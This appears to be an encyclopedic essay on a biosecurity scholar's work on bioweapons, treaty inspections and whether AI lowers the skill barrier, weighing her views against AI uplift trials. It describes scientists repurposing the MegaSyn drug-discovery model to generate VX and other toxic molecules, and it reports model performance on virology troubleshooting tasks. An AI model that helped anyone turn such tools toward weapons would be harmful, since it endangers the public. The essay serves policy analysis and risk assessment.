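In 2011, two university teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, experimented with the H5N1 bird flu virus and set off a dispute over what scientists should publish. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first asked for a halt to publication and the removal of details about the methods, then reversed itself six months later. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote three articles related to the issue in 2013 and 2014. In one of them, "Restricted Science", she and Shannon Fye complained that the debate had largely ignored the main question of whether anyone could repeat the work from the published data alone. The Pandora Report published the article's opening in *New from the Biodefense Faculty*.

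She thinks this is very unlikely. One of the H5N1 studies took ten years to prepare and another four to carry out, and the resulting eight-page article could not contain everything the team had learned. In the book, she argues that limits on publication work against nonproliferation. They make it harder for health authorities to prepare for outbreaks, and they spread the false belief that a paper is enough to make a weapon. They also lead other countries to suspect that the United States is keeping the data for military use.

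Someone can accept most of the book and still want limits on publishing a few papers. Even without complete instructions, a paper can help a government that already employs trained virologists and can spend years on trial and error. Published papers also stay public, and using them may take less skill as tools improve. Her argument is stronger against rules meant to stop untrained terrorists than against rules meant to keep information from other states.

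She also concluded from the dispute that people who do this kind of laboratory work should take part in judging how dangerous it is. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, she wrote that the board changed its mind because of details that its first review had missed and that came out at a World Health Organization meeting of flu researchers.

### Treaty inspections

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that the BWC's members might eventually agree on inspections, which many analysts doubt, and that inspections would be worth having even if they caught no one. She concedes in the book that the measures proposed in 2001 would not have caught a violator in the act. But a team that expects a visit has to stop work, hide equipment and move people. It may lose track of changes that nobody wrote down and be unable to continue where it left off. The treaty already causes some of this disruption by forcing programs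 into secrecy, although she accepts that secrecy also makes them harder to find.

Her preferred model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors regularly visit sites that handle chemicals for civilian purposes. She thinks a biological equivalent should give civilian and biodefense laboratories as much attention as former weapons plants. She also wrote about the treaty's future in "The Bioweapons Convention: A New Approach" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, November 2015).

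Earlier that year, she had taken part in a debate in the *Bulletin* over Seth Baum's proposal that the nuclear powers could deter one another with weapons that posed no significant risk of nuclear winter. In two articles in March 2015, she replied that biological weapons were no alternative to nuclear ones and were unsuitable as a deterrent.

She spoke about disruption again in March 2025, when the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a meeting in Washington for the BWC's 50th anniversary. She called the treaty "strong and worth celebrating", according to George Mason University's *Schar School Professor Highlights Biological Weapons Treaty at National Academies Panel*. She said governments should prioritize disrupting suspected programs because few signs distinguish weapons work from civilian biology.

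Deciding which programs to suspect is difficult. If weapons work leaves so few signs, and US intelligence judges it as badly as she says, governments will sometimes disrupt laboratories that have done nothing wrong. The introduction to the collection by Bertherat and colleagues cites a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915, 18 of which probably never had a program. Routine visits would reduce this problem because they don't depend on suspicion. The risk is greater with other measures in her book, such as sabotage and spreading distrust among a program's staff.

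### Advisory record

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has had regular access to officials since 2008, but there is much less evidence of what they did with her advice. Her longest documented project for a government was about controlling materials. According to her CV at George Mason University, the State Department gave her $103,633 for 2009 to 2012 to organize training for Jordan on export controls and licensing. She ran a workshop in Aqaba in November 2009, wrote a report for the department on Jordan's controls two months later, and held a review of its export control laws in Amman in January 2011. The CV does not record whether Jordan changed its laws as a result.

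It also lists talks at events run by the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and one for Energy Department officials. Most of these show only that the agencies wanted to hear her. A January 2009 briefing on the recruitment of former Soviet scientists is slightly better evidence of demand, because the State Department's nonproliferation bureau requested it.

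The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy organization in Washington, lists her among its experts on biodefense and proliferation. She probably belongs to its Scientist Working Group on Biological and Chemical Security, but the page mentions that group only in the entry for Gregory Koblentz, who directs her program at George Mason. She became his deputy between about 2016, when her online CV ends without listing the post, and January 2024. By then George Mason University (2024) had publicized the Hear This Idea interview, which introduces her as deputy director.

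The clearest sign of her influence is a paper on tacit knowledge that the United States submitted to a meeting of BWC members in August 2015. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, she wrote that the United States quoted her research and Vogel's in the paper and urged members to agree on a definition of tacit knowledge so they could better judge new technologies. She thought this would work better than the existing practice of listing worrying technologies. At the same meeting, Switzerland proposed a committee to review scientific developments, and she supported the idea provided the committee included social scientists and working biologists as well as technical experts.

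Other scholars were making the same case, including James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, who published an article on tacit knowledge and the treaty in 2014. But the US paper shows that her research had reached the people who wrote American policy on the BWC. It does not show that the treaty's other members acted on her research, and in 2016 she was still describing what they could achieve if they did.

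## Her case against the claim that AI makes biological weapons easy

By 2022 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had been arguing for a decade that new technology does not turn untrained people into weapons makers. She gave much the same answer when journalists and biosecurity researchers began asking her about AI, and later developed it in an interview and an article. Several research groups have since tested parts of her argument in experiments.

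### The list of toxic molecules

The first case journalists brought to her was about chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses an AI program called MegaSyn to generate new drug candidates. For a security conference in Switzerland, its scientists had the program generate toxic molecules instead. It produced about 40,000 overnight, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new substances that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. The company made none of them. It published a commentary on the experiment and briefed the White House.

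In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was skeptical of that possibility, saying that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Scientists at the company covered in the article wanted to screen users of AI drug discovery software and limit access to it. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help make weapons.

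Her own university, George Mason, gave a different impression on April 21, 2022, when it announced that she "warns about using AI to create drugs" that could become weapons. The announcement probably refers to the Scientific American article, in which she warned only against rushing to conclusions. That September, the university made a bigger mistake and credited her with developing the AI.

The September notice was about her appearance in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), which the program re-aired as part of *Bad Ideas* (2023). She called the company's paper "a little bit too alarmist". When the reporter compared the output to a book of recipes, she said it was more like a list of ingredients for a cake. She added that scientists who tried to make known chemicals more harmful had very often failed.

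She repeated the point to Hear This Idea, saying that the company did not know whether any of the molecules could be made and that drug candidates often fail after years of development. Her point holds for the new molecules but not for VX, which governments have made. But chemists learn nothing new about VX from seeing it on the list, so her conclusion mostly holds. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up weapons work. Both may be right, because finding candidates faster does not make the chosen one easier to produce.

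### The tool and its user

Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI and biological risk, interviewed her for Hear This Idea, which published the conversation by early 2024. The machine-generated transcript swaps the speakers' names partway through, so her answers about AI appear under his name.

Her main argument was that nobody can judge how dangerous a tool is without knowing who will use it. Libya and Iraq obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, and other governments assumed they could now enrich it. Inspectors later found the equipment still in its crates, because nobody there knew how to use it and some parts were missing. Even experts can save less time than they expect when they work from someone else's design. When the spy Klaus Fuchs passed American bomb designs to the Soviet Union, Soviet physicists dropped their own design to use the American one, and then had to redo the calculations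 and laboratory work they had hoped to skip.

She thinks AI will have the same limits as the laboratory machines she discussed in her book. One of her former students studied the machines that copy DNA and found that they automated only temperature control. When something goes wrong, an inexperienced user cannot tell whether they or the machine caused it.

Righetti suggested that this showed only that new tools take time to spread, and that he might have reason to worry in ten years. Ouagrham-Gormley would not rule out that someone would one day use AI to make a biological weapon. She objected that people go "from zero to 100" with each new technology, when they should ask whether it helps by half a percent, ten percent or not at all. She agreed that even ten percent would be a lot.

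She also said she would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably than about Righetti's example, an automated assistant that could visually check whether cells in a dish were healthy. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of tacit knowledge, and thought a person would always have to be involved somewhere. This part of her case has the least evidence behind it, because none of the programs she studied had such a machine.

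### Three errors in threat assessments

Her fullest statement on AI is *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. In it she argues that warnings about AI repeat a story people have told since the 1980s about synthetic biology, CRISPR and other inventions. She finds three errors in current assessments.

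The most common mistake is to treat access to written information as if it were skill. Besides the transfer to Stepnogorsk, she cites a Soviet smallpox weapon that a second site could not produce without help from the weapon's designers. In her view, a protocol written by AI is just another piece of written information, and users would still have to adapt it to their own site.

She also objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down with better tools. She accepts that some of it fits this definition, but says the definition leaves out unconscious skills and communal knowledge. Organizations also have habits of reasoning and ways of arranging work that help or hinder learning. No individual can have all of this, so even a chatbot that trained one person perfectly would not replace a team.

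The remaining error is to assess only the design of an agent and ignore the later stages of making a weapon. Problems in those stages can ruin the earlier work, and she notes that even the American and Soviet programs sometimes had contamination problems they could not overcome. She thinks assessments of AI also understate how hard it is to fit the stages together.

Her emphasis on the later stages fits agents such as anthrax, which do not spread from person to person, better than contagious diseases. A group that wanted to start an epidemic, and did not care whom it killed, might not need a weapon in the sense she means, a possibility she does not discuss in the article. Such a group would still need the laboratory skills, so her other two points would apply.

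She argues that AI advice cannot replace practice for either beginners or experts. Beginners cannot tell whether the advice is right, and even correct advice would not give them manual skill or the judgment to adapt the advice. Experts can evaluate it, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. She grants that AI may help experts find and fix problems in their experiments. She also made the point about beginners in *Bio hazards* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, where she said that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

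She wants analysts to ask which stage of a program a technology helps with, whether the help carries over to other stages, what new problems it causes, and what expertise it requires. She again recommends export controls and treaty inspections, which disrupt programs whatever tools they use. She thinks governments should regulate AI only after watching what scientists can and cannot do with it in real experiments, though she does not call it harmless. The National Academies or the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, could organize such studies.

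It is a sensible way to find out what AI does for professionals, but it would reveal much less about beginners or a secret team with some training. Waiting for a full demonstration also raises a legal problem. According to *Bio hazards*, making the components of a weapon to measure AI's contribution would probably violate the BWC. A Microsoft team designed modified DNA sequences to test the screening of mail-order DNA but never made them, after a warning that doing so might look like weapons development. Some of the evidence she wants on the later stages may therefore never exist, and a government that insisted on it might never regulate.

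In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

### The argument that AI removes the barrier

The most direct challenge to her position is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), by Roger Brent, a biologist, and Greg McKelvey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argued that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. In their view, people can put most of the knowledge that matters into words, and a language model can pass it on.

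As evidence, they cited historical cases of people who taught themselves difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for an attack in 2011. They also tested three models released in 2024 and judged them able to guide a user accurately through recreating a virus. They criticized the usual tests for overlooking how much AI might help people who already have some skill.

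Others share their view. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2026 that AI is removing the tacit knowledge barrier. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* quotes McKelvey, Jason Matheny (RAND's president) and a co-author as writing that the remaining barriers "are falling apart". A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that AI tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to design or manufacture biological weapons. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

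Brent and McKelvey have a good point that her evidence shows weapons scientists learned from colleagues, but not that they had to. She draws on veterans of state programs, whose institutes taught them that way. Scientists in the Soviet Union had no knowledgeable AI assistant they could ask, at any hour, what had gone wrong.

Their evidence has gaps too. Explosives are not alive, and her argument depends largely on how unpredictable living organisms are. Showing that a model gives accurate guidance also doesn't establish that a beginner can follow it. Her complaint about narrow definitions of tacit knowledge reads like a reply to them, although she does not name them. Most of this disagreement is about what happens when an inexperienced person tries to follow a model's advice in a laboratory, which researchers can test.

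### Experiments with beginners and experts

The best test so far is a randomized trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It measured uplift, the ability a tool adds to what a user could do without it. People with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results.

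AI made no significant difference. Of the 153 participants, four in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. People who relied heavily on the chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told *The Economist* that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that beginners cannot recognize bad advice. It is also evidence against the idea that accurate text is enough, at least with the models of mid-2025. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial makes it unlikely that those models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but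 it doesn't rule out that they could help an occasional beginner succeed.

Two other findings fit her argument less well. First, nine people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without the long side-by-side training that she considers necessary for passing on the deepest skills. Righetti, who was also one of the trial's authors, told *The Economist* that this should not be dismissed. Second, participants in both groups said that YouTube was the most useful resource. She had told Hear This Idea that the internet can carry only explicit knowledge, but a video shows how someone moves and what a result looks like, so it may pass on some of what she calls tacit knowledge. However, the trial did not test whether videos improved participants' work.

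AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the research division of the American firm Scale AI, people without biology training answered questions and did coding tasks. They got more than 17 percent right with LLMs, compared with about 5 percent using the internet alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting experiments, they scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Experts who took parts of the same test averaged 22 percent.

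These results are evidence that beginners can get troubleshooting advice, but not that they can carry it out, which is where the Active Site participants failed. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between their results does not measure tacit knowledge, but she would predict a gap of this kind. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on the virology test by themselves, about twice what the beginners scored with AI. Some of that difference may come from newer models, and some probably comes from the users, which is why she judges models and users together.

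She concedes that AI can help trained people. *Bio hazards* reports tests in which Anthropic's models helped biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better protocols than similar experts who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail, and the models encouraged experts who proposed unworkable ideas. This fits her view that experts would have to check AI's advice in the laboratory. But getting a better first draft sooner still helps an expert, who could find the remaining errors through the ordinary trial and error that she describes. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is particularly worried about people with some expertise.

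All these results are getting old. In the six months that Active Site took to publish, developers released four models with better biological abilities, and Torres thought they were less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers. Active Site planned a second trial for later in 2026. But EconoTimes reported in October that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found that models were better at biology questions but still struggled to complete one common genetic design task from start to finish. If models stop making errors that beginners cannot catch, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley will lose one of her arguments. She could still argue that correct advice does not give people hands-on skill, which a new trial could test directly.

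No published experiment tests her claims about whole programs. The Active Site participants worked alone, openly and with a harmless agent, and they did not have to keep a project funded for years or turn an agent into a weapon. No study has examined whether AI could help someone keep production going long enough to make a weapon at scale. Her evidence on these matters is still the history of five programs that all began before language models existed. AI might help with some of this work, for example by reducing the number of specialists a secret program has to recruit and trust, but she does not consider that possibility in the article.

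### Who uses her work

The press, including *Scientific American*, *Radiolab* and *The Economist*, has mostly presented her as a skeptic. Among researchers, her clearest connection is with Righetti, who acknowledges her among the many people he consulted for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report on turning AI test scores into estimates of risk. The acknowledgement shows only that he talked to her, not that he agreed with her or relied on her findings.

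Researchers who worry about AI also cite her 2014 book to show that past bioweapons programs failed because they lacked expertise or applied it badly. If expertise has been the main barrier, a tool that supplied it would be especially dangerous, so her research gives AI companies a reason to test whether their models can supply it.
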